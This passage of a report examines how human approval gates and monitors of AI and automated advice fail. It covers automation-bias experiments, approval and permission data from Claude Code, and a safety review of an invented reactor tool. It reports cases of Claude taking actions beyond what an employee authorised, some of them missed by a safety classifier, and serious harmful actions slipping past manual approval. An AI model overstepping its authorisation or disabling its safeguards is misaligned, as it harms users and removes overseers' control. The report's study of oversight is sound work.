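More time can help or hurt, depending on when the advice arrives. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people saw an AI prediction at the start of a task. Those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. When Cao and colleagues showed the recommendation after people had given their own answer, those with more time were more likely to accept it. In both cases, extra time seems to have made people more willing to move away from the first answer they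 saw or gave. None of the participants were experts in the tasks. A longer pause at the reactor's approval gate might therefore help an operator who has started from the tool's number, but it would not replace an independent measurement.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment is a reason to ask for approval less often, but only a trial that varied the number of prompts at random could confirm that this works. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases.

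Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors the participants caught. Checking only borderline cases can miss errors. The algorithm in the nursing study failed on cases that people found easy, and an overseer who looked only at difficult ones would have skipped them.

*Warnings about a particular output.* *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, all trained in AI. They assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

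The trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so we can't tell which of them helped. The ratings were averages from three other language models. Those models may be better at spotting errors that a researcher inserted than errors that ChatGPT makes itself, because models trained in similar ways can make the same mistakes. The benefit could therefore be smaller in real use.

A general warning appears to help less. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable. Such a warning doesn't tell the clinician which advice to doubt.

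In the nursing study, notes highlighting relevant data made no significant difference when participants also saw a prediction, even if the data didn't support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". Designers often hope that people who see a machine's reasons will notice when those reasons are bad.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, had a similar result. When a model gave biased answers, physicians' own answers often failed to improve or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The physicians tended to rate the biased answers less favourably, so they seem to have sensed a problem without being able to correct it. However, Mastrianni and colleagues cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, as well as one in which they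 increased it, and suggest that the type of explanation and the difficulty of the task matter.

Wrong advice still lowered the scores of physicians in the first ChatGPT trial, even though they had received 20 hours of AI training. The training may have reduced this effect, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

### Why no single rate carries over

Wrong advice reduced performance among radiologists, physicians and nursing students, and paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through. The main exception is the trauma experiment, in which many clinicians had decided before they received the advice. Overall, the experiments support reasonably consistently the idea that people often fail to stop a wrong output, especially if they have not formed their own view. The effect varies too much in size to give a general rate.

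Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Anthropic counted how often testers refused a single command, which they could only approve or block. The physicians' answers could be partly wrong, and their scores also gave credit for the quality of their reasoning. The nursing study measured levels of concern.

People also defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A tester can recognise a clearly dangerous command by reading it, so most testers who miss one were probably not paying attention. A physician may study a recommendation closely and still lack the knowledge to see that it is wrong, so fewer prompts might help testers but would do little for physicians.

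People also respond to how often a machine is wrong. The physicians in the ChatGPT trials could encounter errors in half of their cases, and the trauma clinicians in a quarter of the recommendations they received, so both groups had a chance to become wary. A tool in a well-run plant may be wrong once in a thousand recommendations. Operators who have never seen it fail could block a much smaller share of its errors than these trials suggest.

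*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) cites research showing that people may also overreact to one poor recommendation from an algorithm and trust it too little afterwards. To prevent this, the experimenters told participants in advance that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time and might miss images that looked easy. The instructions in an experiment can therefore affect how many wrong outputs people accept.

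Control rooms differ from these settings because the process keeps changing while operators decide. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes an experiment in a simulated formaldehyde plant with four groups of 23 people, most of them chemical engineering students. One group had an AI decision-support system, so that the researchers could measure how much it improved performance and reduced errors. That helps in deciding whether to install such a tool, but the reactor's designers would also need to know what operators do when its advice is wrong. They cannot assume that the testers' 13.6 per cent or the physicians' rough 60 per cent applies to control rooms.

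## Records from deployed systems: what approval rates show

Unlike an experimenter, a company that runs a real approval gate usually doesn't know which proposals are wrong. But its software logs every click, so it can calculate the *approval rate*, the share of all proposals that people accept. A rate close to 100 per cent might mean that the AI is very good or that nobody is checking, and the company can't tell which from the rate alone.

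### Approvals in Claude Code

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it reported that users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts they see in ordinary use. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93 per cent, so refusals fell from 7 to 3 per cent. This may be because the agent improved or because users started checking less. Neither post gives the period or the number of prompts behind its figure, so the size of the change is also uncertain.

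Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it takes the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. It points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, which shows that they are willing to refuse some kinds of proposal. But the 39 per cent doesn't measure how many dangerous plans users catch, because a user may reject a plan simply to ask for a different approach, and plans may be wrong more often than single commands.

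Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. So serious mistakes do get past manual approval in real work. The comparison between the two modes is less reliable, because users chose their mode and may have used each for different tasks. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it graded, and flagged sessions are not typical.

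### How a standing permission turns one decision into many

Users can tell Claude Code to stop asking for approval of a type of command by clicking "don't ask again" or writing a rule in their settings. Some rules are narrow, such as one that lets the agent run a code formatter. Others cover every command that starts the Python interpreter, which can run code that does anything from sorting a list to deleting a database. A user who writes such a rule approves all the programs it covers at once, before the agent has written most of them.

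Broad rules are common. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. It says 5 per cent allow any shell command outright and another 43 per cent have interpreter rules that allow nearly as much. If the last two figures are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

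Users can also turn the prompts off altogether, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions start with them off. At some point, 62 per cent of users have either turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

The approval rate does not count commands that run without a prompt. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands and standing rules approve 700 automatically. The user sees the other 300 and refuses 9, which is 3 per cent of the prompts but only 0.9 per cent of all commands. Standing rules also limit how many mistakes a careful user can catch. If mistakes were equally common in both groups, a user who blocked 90 per cent of the wrong commands they saw would stop only 27 per cent of all wrong commands (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27).

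Auto mode suspends the broadest rules until the user switches to another mode. Otherwise, as the earlier Anthropic post explains, the commands most capable of causing damage would never reach its classifier.

### Why careful and careless reviewers can look alike

Suppose an AI tool makes 10,000 proposals and 98 per cent of them are correct. Two reviewers each reject 1 per cent of the correct proposals. One rejects 10 per cent of the wrong proposals and the other rejects 90 per cent.

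| | Blocks 10% of errors | Blocks 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals approved, out of 9,800 | 9,702 | 9,702 |
| Wrong proposals approved, out of 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Approval rate | 98.8% | 97.2% |

The careless reviewer lets through nine times as many errors, but the approval rates differ by only 1.6 percentage points. Even that gap would disappear if the careless reviewer wrongly rejected 2.6 per cent of correct proposals instead of 1 per cent, since both reviewers would then have an approval rate of 97.2 per cent.

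In general, if *p* is the share of proposals that are right, *r* the share of right proposals that reviewers reject, and *b* the block rate, then:

approval rate = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

A log of clicks gives the approval rate, but that rate depends on how often the tool is wrong, how often the reviewer rejects wrong proposals, and how often the reviewer rejects correct ones. An approval rate of 97 per cent fits a tool that is wrong 3 per cent of the time and a reviewer who rejects every error and nothing else. It also fits a reviewer who rejects 3 per cent of proposals at random and so blocks only 3 per cent of errors. The tool has little effective authority over the first reviewer's decisions and a great deal over the second's.

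The approval rate becomes informative once someone has separately estimated how often the tool is wrong, because reviewers cannot block more wrong proposals than they reject in total. If 10 per cent of proposals are wrong and reviewers reject 3 per cent of all proposals, they block at most 30 per cent of the errors.

Measuring the block rate requires someone to establish independently which proposals were wrong. Anthropic did this on a small scale for an early version of its classifier. It collected 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee had authorised, and the classifier missed 17 per cent of them. In a sample of 10,000 real actions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Those cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action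 or a later check had flagged it, so they leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

### Overrides at Polish job centres

Public agencies have run similar gates for longer. In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles with a computerised questionnaire. Each answer had a fixed score, so this was conventional software, not machine learning. About a third of people fell into the third profile, which excluded them from most of the available help, and they had no right to appeal. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the government first intended the tool to advise staff, who would make the final decision.

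Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures from 2015 showing that counsellors changed an unemployed person's profile in only 0.58 per cent of cases. The same figures show that 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, which suggests much more active supervision. The two figures are compatible because each counsellor dealt with so many people. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and 0.58 per cent of 234 is between one and two changes each.

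Disagreeing with the software took more effort than agreeing with it. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all such changes. The software filled in 8 of the 24 answers from existing records. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each of the other 16 questions. AlgorithmWatch also reports that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Staff do not seem to have accepted the profiles out of trust, since 44 per cent of job centres told a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work.

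Neither account gives the number of wrong profiles, so the block rate is unknown. If the software misplaced even 5 per cent of people, counsellors could have corrected at most about one in nine of its errors (0.58 ÷ 5 = 0.116).

The 0.58 per cent also understates the counsellors' influence, because they entered the answers to 16 of the software's 24 questions, matching what a person said to a fixed list. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people. Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score. A counsellor who chooses answers to produce a particular profile has decided the outcome, but the log would record only that they accepted the software's result. AlgorithmWatch found that the computer made the final decision in many offices and was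 one part of a broader assessment in others.

The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use.

### A staff target tied to a prediction

A reviewer may also accept a recommendation they believe is wrong if their employer penalises disagreement. The best-known example involves naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth, and its program nH Predict. The program estimates how many days of further care a patient leaving hospital will need by comparing them with a database of earlier patients. Both companies have described it as only a guide.

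STAT, a health news outlet, reports in its series *Denied by AI* that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length the program projected, and that employees who did not follow it closely risked losing their jobs. Ars Technica, citing documents that STAT obtained, reports that the target was 3 per cent in 2022 and 1 per cent in 2023.

Suppose the 1 per cent target applies to each case manager's total, and one manager has 50 patients with an average predicted stay of 20 days. The predicted total is 1,000 days, so the manager can exceed it by only 10. If three patients each need five more days than predicted, the manager misses the target unless other patients leave earlier than predicted. The older 3 per cent target would have allowed 30 extra days. Under either target, a high rate of agreement with the program would show mainly that staff were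 meeting their target. Better training or more time per case would not help a manager who already knows that the prediction is wrong.

Journalists drew these findings from internal documents and interviews, and no court has ruled on them in the proceedings described here. Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in 2023. In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that the company forces its nurses and physicians to "adhere precisely" to nH Predict's output. The company denies this and says in the *Letter from Defendants* (2025) that physician reviewers, not the program, make coverage decisions.

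In March 2026 the two sides were still arguing over evidence. The National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, including whether the company designed it "to supplant physician decision-making". It also reports that the judge refused the request for records of staff incentives, which might have helped settle the dispute about targets. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* lists one more successful request than the National Law Review does, so the exact scope of the order is unclear from the coverage.

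The lawsuit is also the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, by a critic of the industry, explains that the figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is weak evidence about the other 99.8 per cent.

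Official figures cover many more appeals but have a similar limitation. The US health department's inspector general examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, at insurers covering 29.3 million people. According to PALTmed's summary, *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026), insurers denied 12 per cent of requests. Patients or their providers appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the appealed denials. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17 per cent of all denials were wrong (0.18 × 0.95 = 0.171). The share could be far higher, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were also wrong.

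The American Hospital Association reports a 97 per cent reversal rate for naviHealth's denials. But these figures concern admission to a facility, whereas the lawsuit is about how long patients may stay. The published summaries also do not show which denials involved an algorithm. The figures are evidence that naviHealth's review process made many mistakes, but not that nH Predict caused them.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, comes closer to showing the effect of automation. The share of requests for care after a hospital stay that UnitedHealthcare denied rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process. In early 2021 it tested a separate model and found that reviews became faster and denials more frequent. According to its minutes, an internal committee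 attributed the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed.

If the committee was right, the model made the reviews more accurate. But reviewers may instead have issued wrong denials because they followed the model. Either way, the model would have changed outcomes, and the minutes do not show whether reviewers would have stopped it when it was wrong. The subcommittee's staff did not settle whether technology or human discretion drove the overall rise. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations noted that the insurers' staff "may have been pressured" to follow the machines' recommendations, although the insurers insisted that humans made all final denials. The two members asked the company which policies it had adopted since October 2025 to prevent this.

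### SCHUFA: a legal test of effective authority

European courts have had to decide whether a company can avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the formal decision to someone else. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must have safeguards, such as the right to contest the decision and to have a human intervene.

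SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and sells them to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, which is the same argument designers make for an advisory system.

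The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so that the score plays a determining role in whether the person gets credit. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. SCHUFA, the company that calculated the score, had no nominal authority over the loan, but the Court in effect tested for effective authority by looking at what happened in practice when a score was low.

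The Court's main reason was to prevent circumvention. If calculating a score were only a preparatory step, the agency would escape the rules because it made no decision. The lender might still be subject to them, but it generally does not know how the agency calculated the score, so it could not give the applicant the explanation she had a right to. By treating the score as a decision, the Court placed the duty to explain on the agency, which knows how the score works.

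In its ruling, the Court relied on a rate of agreement rather than a block rate. This rate is more informative than an overall approval rate because it covers only the cases in which the score counted against the applicant. But a bank would produce the same figure if its staff investigated every low score and found nearly all of them justified. This may not matter to the applicant, who needs an explanation of the score either way, but an engineer needs more evidence than the Court did to know whether the bank would catch a wrong score.

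The judgment leaves unclear when a credit score counts as a decision. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the same score could be a decision for a lender that relies on it alone but not for one that treats it as one factor among several. The agency may have to inform people before it processes their data, but at that point it cannot know how each customer will use the score. Employers and insurers also use credit scores, which makes this even harder. The article suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, however it is later used.

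The case also involved two organisations, one that calculated the score and another that acted on it. The Court did not have to say how much checking is enough when a bank's employee reviews a score from the bank's own software. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 addresses this more directly, treating a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The Act does not set a minimum block rate, so an organisation still has to work out what evidence would show that its reviewers' involvement is meaningful.

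## Reviewing a design on paper

A reviewer can often find authority that the design summary leaves out by examining the drawings, control logic, account settings and maintenance procedures. These exist before the system goes into service, when there are no approval rates or accident reports yet. The reviewer can work through them in six steps, each using the results of earlier ones.

At the invented reactor, the designers submit a short summary of their case, which relies on the operator's approval, the 5-point cap and the high-temperature trip, set at 144 °C.

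The summary omits that the trip opens the same valve the tool adjusts, and that the control system inhibits the trip in *optimising mode*, the only mode in which the tool makes recommendations. The tool saves water by running the vessel warmer, at about 142 °C, where a noisy thermometer would keep setting off false trips. Nobody has concealed either fact. The valve is on the piping drawing and the inhibition is in the control logic, but no document mentions both.

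### Step 1: Trace every path from an output to an effect

The reviewer traces each output of the AI component to the point where it changes something in the world. The designers' summary describes only the intended path, from the tool's recommendation through the operator's click and the control system to the valve.

Reviewers can easily miss the influence an AI component has through people. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for the UK nuclear regulator, gives the example of an AI component that analyses logs and cannot trip the plant. It can still affect safety, because an operator reads its diagnosis and may act on it. Designers who claim such a component is independent of the safety functions must therefore account for its advice to people. They must also identify everything the component could do, which Adelard considers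 unlikely to be possible for a system with significant autonomy.

Suppose the reviewer finds such a path at the reactor, where each week an engineer sets the starting flow by averaging the changes operators accepted the week before. If the tool keeps recommending slightly too little water, the starting flow drifts down, even though the engineer never looks at the recommendations.

The tool can also gain authority through shared data. It writes its predicted temperature to the plant's database, and the alarm software uses the prediction to suppress alarms for expected rises. If the prediction is wrong, the software can suppress a real alarm.

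Updates are also a path. The supplier retrains the tool twice a year and installs the new version remotely, so its behaviour changes without anyone at the plant approving it. Adelard warns that changing the training data or process alters a model's behaviour in ways that engineers cannot feasibly predict and that may seem unrelated to the change. Test results for the old version are therefore weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

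A component can also affect a safeguard by changing how often the plant needs it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, classes this as an indirect impact on safety. Suppose the trip is always on, as the designers' summary implies, and fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If the plant needs the trip once in ten years, the trip fails when needed about once in 1,000 years. If running warmer raises the need to twice a year, that becomes about once in 50 years, even though nobody has changed the trip and every recommendation was what the designers intended.

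### Step 2: Build an authority table

For each actuator, the reviewer lists everything that can command it, the limits on those commands, which command wins a conflict, and who can disable whom. The table for the cooling valve looks like this:

| | Tool, through the operator's click | Operator, by hand | Trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible command | Raise or lower the flow | Set any flow | Open the valve fully |
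| Limit per command | 5 points | None | Not applicable |
| Limit in total | None | None | Not applicable |
| In a conflict | Loses to the trip | Loses to the trip | Wins, if active |
| Who or what can disable it | The operator | The trip, while it is active | Optimising mode; maintenance staff |

To fill in the columns, the reviewer has to trace each signal to a physical part. This reveals the first omitted fact, that the trip's signal and the tool's end at the same valve. The lack of a limit on the total reduction is also a finding, because repeated cuts can take the flow from 60 per cent to 30. A similar table for the 737 MAX's stabilizer would have shown a limit of 2.5 degrees for each MCAS command and no limit on the total movement.

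Settings need their own rows, because anyone who can change a limit has authority over what that limit restricts. If the 5-point cap is a number in a file that the tool's supplier can edit, the plant's protection depends on who has edit access to that file.

Adelard describes three places where designers can bound an AI component's output. They can build the bound into the component, impose it from outside with conventional software or hardware, or use a physical constraint, such as one that keeps a valve from opening too far. The reactor's designers could fit a mechanical stop that keeps the valve at least 50 per cent open. No update or change of permissions could remove the stop.

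The reviewer would still have to check combinations of settings, because a flow of 50 per cent may be safe when the reactor is making one product and unsafe when making another. Adelard adds that proving every permitted output safe does not justify using AI, because the same proof would hold if a random number generator chose the outputs. The designers also have to show that the tool does the job better than a conventional controller.

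### Step 3: Analyse the control actions with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She and John Thomas explain it in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). STPA treats accidents as failures of control, so it covers accidents in which every part did what its designers intended as well as those in which something broke.

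Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the reactor, the loss is an injury from a ruptured vessel and the hazard is a temperature above 150 °C. They then draw the *control structure*, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between people and components. The tool advises the operator, the operator and the trip can both command the valve, and the thermometer sends its readings to the tool, the operator and the trip.

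Next, the analysts take each command in the diagram and look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. There are four types of *unsafe control action*:

| Type | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a command that the plant needs | The vessel heats up, the tool recommends nothing, and the operator leaves the flow alone |
| Somebody gives a command that causes a hazard | The operator accepts a cut in cooling while the vessel is heating up |
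| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator accepts an increase only after the vessel has passed 147 °C, when overshoot will carry it over the limit |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The operator ends an increase before the vessel has cooled |

The last stage is to write *causal scenarios*, the handbook's term for explanations of how each unsafe action could happen. An operator might accept a cut while the vessel is heating up because the thermometer reads low, or because the screen displays the tool's predicted temperature more prominently than the measured one. The tool may have been trained on data from winter, when the cooling water was colder. If nothing on the screen shows that the trip is off, the operator may also believe that it would catch any mistake.

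The analysts do the same for the trip, whose only command is to open the valve. One unsafe action is failing to open it when the vessel passes 144 °C. A broken relay would explain this failure, and so would optimising mode. Identifying optimising mode as a possible cause reveals the second omitted fact. Analysts also consider correct commands that have no effect, for instance because the valve has stuck.

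Two older methods start from different points. In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. They would probably find the stuck valve, but they could miss the inhibition, because a trip that is off by design has not failed. In *fault tree analysis*, engineers start with an accident and work back through the combinations of events that could cause it. A fault tree for an overheated vessel would include the inhibition only if someone thought to add it as an event.

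Adelard recommends modelling a system from several viewpoints, including control relationships of the kind STPA uses, the operators' tasks and the supply chain. Analysts then challenge each model with *guidewords*, short prompts such as "more", "less" and "other". For example, "more" might lead them to ask what happens if the tool's recommendation arrives twice.

### Step 4: Look for shared causes of failure

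*Dependent-failure analysis* is a search for single causes that could defeat several safeguards. The reviewer takes each pair of safeguards and lists everything both rely on. For the operator and the trip, the list might include these items:

| Shared item | A fault that could defeat both |
|---|---|
| Thermometer | It reads low, so the operator accepts a cut and the trip does not act |
| Cooling valve | It sticks partly closed, so neither the operator nor the trip can open it |
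| Power supply | It fails, which blanks the operator's screen and stops the trip's logic |
| Software | One program runs both the screen and the trip, and it freezes |
| Maintenance | A technician calibrates the operator's gauge and the trip's thermometer against the same faulty reference |

The last row applies even if the plant has two thermometers, because separate parts can still share a technician, a procedure or a batch of spares. None of these appears on a wiring diagram. The earlier beta-factor calculation showed why such shared dependencies can matter more than the reliability of either safeguard.

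Designers sometimes propose a second AI model to check the first. Adelard doubts that two models will fail independently if they differ only in small ways, such as the order of the training data, because the effect of such differences is unpredictable and wrong data or incomplete requirements would affect both models. TR 5469 lists stronger kinds of diversity, including separate teams, different training data, different sensors and a different type of AI.

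A model's own confidence score is an even weaker safeguard. Adelard points out that a monitor reading the component's internal state is usually part of the component or depends on its outputs, and warns against treating such a score as a probability. If the reactor tool reports 95 per cent confidence in a cut, the reviewer should not count that as an independent check.

### Step 5: Tabulate the modes and overrides

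The reviewer now lists every operating mode and records which safeguards are active in each.

| Mode | Tool | Trip |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Off | Off for the first hour |
| Manual running | Off | On |
| Optimising | On | Off |
| Maintenance | Off | Off |

The trip is never on at the same time as the tool, so it can't protect against the tool's mistakes. In the Tempe crash, Volvo's emergency braking was likewise off while Uber's self-driving system was on.

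The earlier temperature calculation shows the consequence. Suppose a series of accepted cuts has reduced the flow to 30 per cent, so that the vessel can heat up by 4 °C a minute. With the trip off, the last protection is an alarm at 144 °C, and the operator's response and the plant's delays take 5.5 minutes. The vessel would reach 144 + (4 × 5.5) + 3 = 169 °C, which is 19 °C over the limit of 150 °C.

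For each inhibition, the reviewer also finds out who approved it, whether it expires, whether the operator can see it and what problem it solved. Here the problem was false trips. Three thermometers with a majority vote would reduce them without turning the trip off. Alternatively, the plant could run cooler and save less water.

The plant needs both the trip turned back on and the limit on total change that was missing in step 2. With the trip alone, the vessel would still reach 153 °C with the flow at 30 per cent, as calculated earlier.

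### Step 6: Compare the permissions held with those needed

The reactor tool needs permission to read the temperature and flow and to put recommendations on the operator's screen. Suppose the installers gave it an engineer's account to set it up quickly, and nobody changed this afterwards. That account can also set the valve directly, edit the 5-point cap and select the operating mode.

The earlier steps show that selecting optimising mode turns off the trip, so a component with permission to select the mode can disable its main safeguard with an ordinary command. The reviewer can see this danger only by comparing the list of permissions with the table of modes, because "select operating mode" might look harmless on the list alone.

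The remedy is to give the tool a separate account with only the permissions it needs, and to enforce those limits outside the tool, as with the permission ceilings AWS offers for AI agents. The reviewer should repeat the comparison after every update, because temporary permissions often stay in place after the work is done.

The review shows that the designers' summary does not describe the plant accurately. In optimising mode, a series of bad recommendations, if accepted, could overheat the vessel too quickly for the operator to prevent it. The tool therefore belongs in a stricter category of *MIL-STD-882E* than its documents suggest.

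### Whether a control valve can also be a safety valve

IEC 61511 is the main international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants. Cahill's *Control Valves in Process Safety Applications* summarises the standard's clause on shared devices, drawing on a paper by Riyaz Ali, a colleague at the valve maker Emerson. Under the clause, engineers may not use a safety device for ordinary control if the device's failure would upset the process and so create the need for the safety function, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

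The reactor's valve is the kind of device the clause restricts. If it sticks partly closed, the vessel heats up and the trip cannot open it. Specialists disagree about how much the exception allows. On Ali's reading, such a valve must not be the only one the safety function relies on. Kenexis, a consultancy, reads the standard as ruling out any single part whose failure both starts the hazard and blocks the safety system. It gives the example of a flow meter that freezes at a normal reading. The controller may then close the valve that feeds a furnace's tubes, while the trip that should detect the low flow receives the same frozen reading.

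According to the Process Improvement Institute, another consultancy, some reputable chemical companies do share a valve but add a separate solenoid, an electrically operated device that releases the air holding the valve in position, and justify this with a fault tree. At the reactor, a solenoid would protect against a fault in the electronics that position the valve but could not free a jammed valve. The institute reports that many specialists also doubt that companies can keep human errors from affecting both functions over the life of a plant. The consultancy exida says that when a shared device fails, it usually both creates extra demand for the safety system and makes that system less reliable.

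These firms sell equipment or advice, and their accounts are interpretations of the standard. But they agree that sharing needs a specific justification, and the reactor's designers have offered none. A second valve for the trip would be easier to defend than an analysis of the shared one.

Norway's offshore petroleum regulator requires in its Facilities Regulations that a process safety system be able to perform its functions independently of other systems. The wording is general, so a reviewer would still have to decide which shared parts break the rule.

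The process standard has not changed recently. The document set IEC (2026) published in February still contains the main part from 2016, with an amendment from 2017. The parent standard, IEC 61508, is under revision, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition. The IEC's draft of the hardware part adds requirements on common-cause failures.

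### Separation in cars

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) is the main standard for electronic safety in cars. Under it, engineers rate safety requirements from A to D, with D the most demanding. If a low-rated component shares a computer with a high-rated one, the engineers must demonstrate *freedom from interference*, meaning that a fault in one component cannot spread to the other and violate a safety requirement. Otherwise, they must develop both to the higher rating.

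A voice assistant that shares a processor with the brakes, for example, must not be able to overwrite the brakes' memory, use up their processing time or corrupt their messages. Freedom from interference is weaker than full *independence*, which also rules out failures with a common cause. The assistant and the brakes could be free from interference and still both stop working when the power fails.

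Neither property protects against a component that works as intended but makes a bad decision. Uber's software in Tempe did not need to corrupt anything to cause a collision. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers AI in vehicles separately. In February 2026, ISO registered proposals for two new documents under the same number, one on concepts and one on general requirements.

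### Standards for AI in safety systems

Conventional safety standards offer little help with the AI component itself. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, explains that AI techniques differ greatly from those the standards recommend, so designers need other arguments to show that AI is safe. TR 5469 notes that some standards forbid AI outright.

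TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety. At level A, the AI is part of a safety-related system. At level B, engineers use it only to develop one. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, the AI has no effect on it because of "sufficient segregation and behaviour control". Running the AI in an isolated software environment is one way to achieve this.

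TR 5469 also grades the technology by whether engineers can verify it. Class I technology fits existing safety standards, and class II needs extra methods. Nobody knew of adequate methods for class III when the report came out in January 2024. Many neural networks fall into class II or III.

At level D, designers can apply ordinary safety concepts whatever the class of technology, and the AI may even continue to learn in service. With class III technology at any other level, they have no recognised way to reduce the risk enough. This gives them a strong incentive to claim level D, so a reviewer should examine that claim more closely than any other. The reactor tool does not qualify for level D because it runs the vessel warmer, which increases the need for the trip, and adjusts the same valve that the trip opens. It belongs at level C at best, and arguably at a higher level while the trip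 is off.

TR 5469 also covers limits on an AI controller's commands. Very tight limits make the AI behave like the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI. Fixed limits may also be unsuitable when a system responds slowly. Simplex addresses this problem with its recoverable region.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information without binding designers. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* page, the first part will cover AI within safety functions and also non-AI safety functions that protect a system containing AI, as in the reactor. DIN also lists the second part, on guidance, as a project. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will give examples, and its committee draft finished a round of comments in April 2026. Until the specification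 is final, designers can comply only with a draft.

Adelard's report for the nuclear regulator is also advice, not regulation. It suggests three claims that could justify an AI component: the plant can tolerate any failure of the AI, something else prevents a failure from causing harm, or the AI removes greater risks than it adds. The reactor's designers were relying on the second claim, which fails in optimising mode. They could not rely on the third instead, because saving water would not make the vessel safer.

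### How well the methods work

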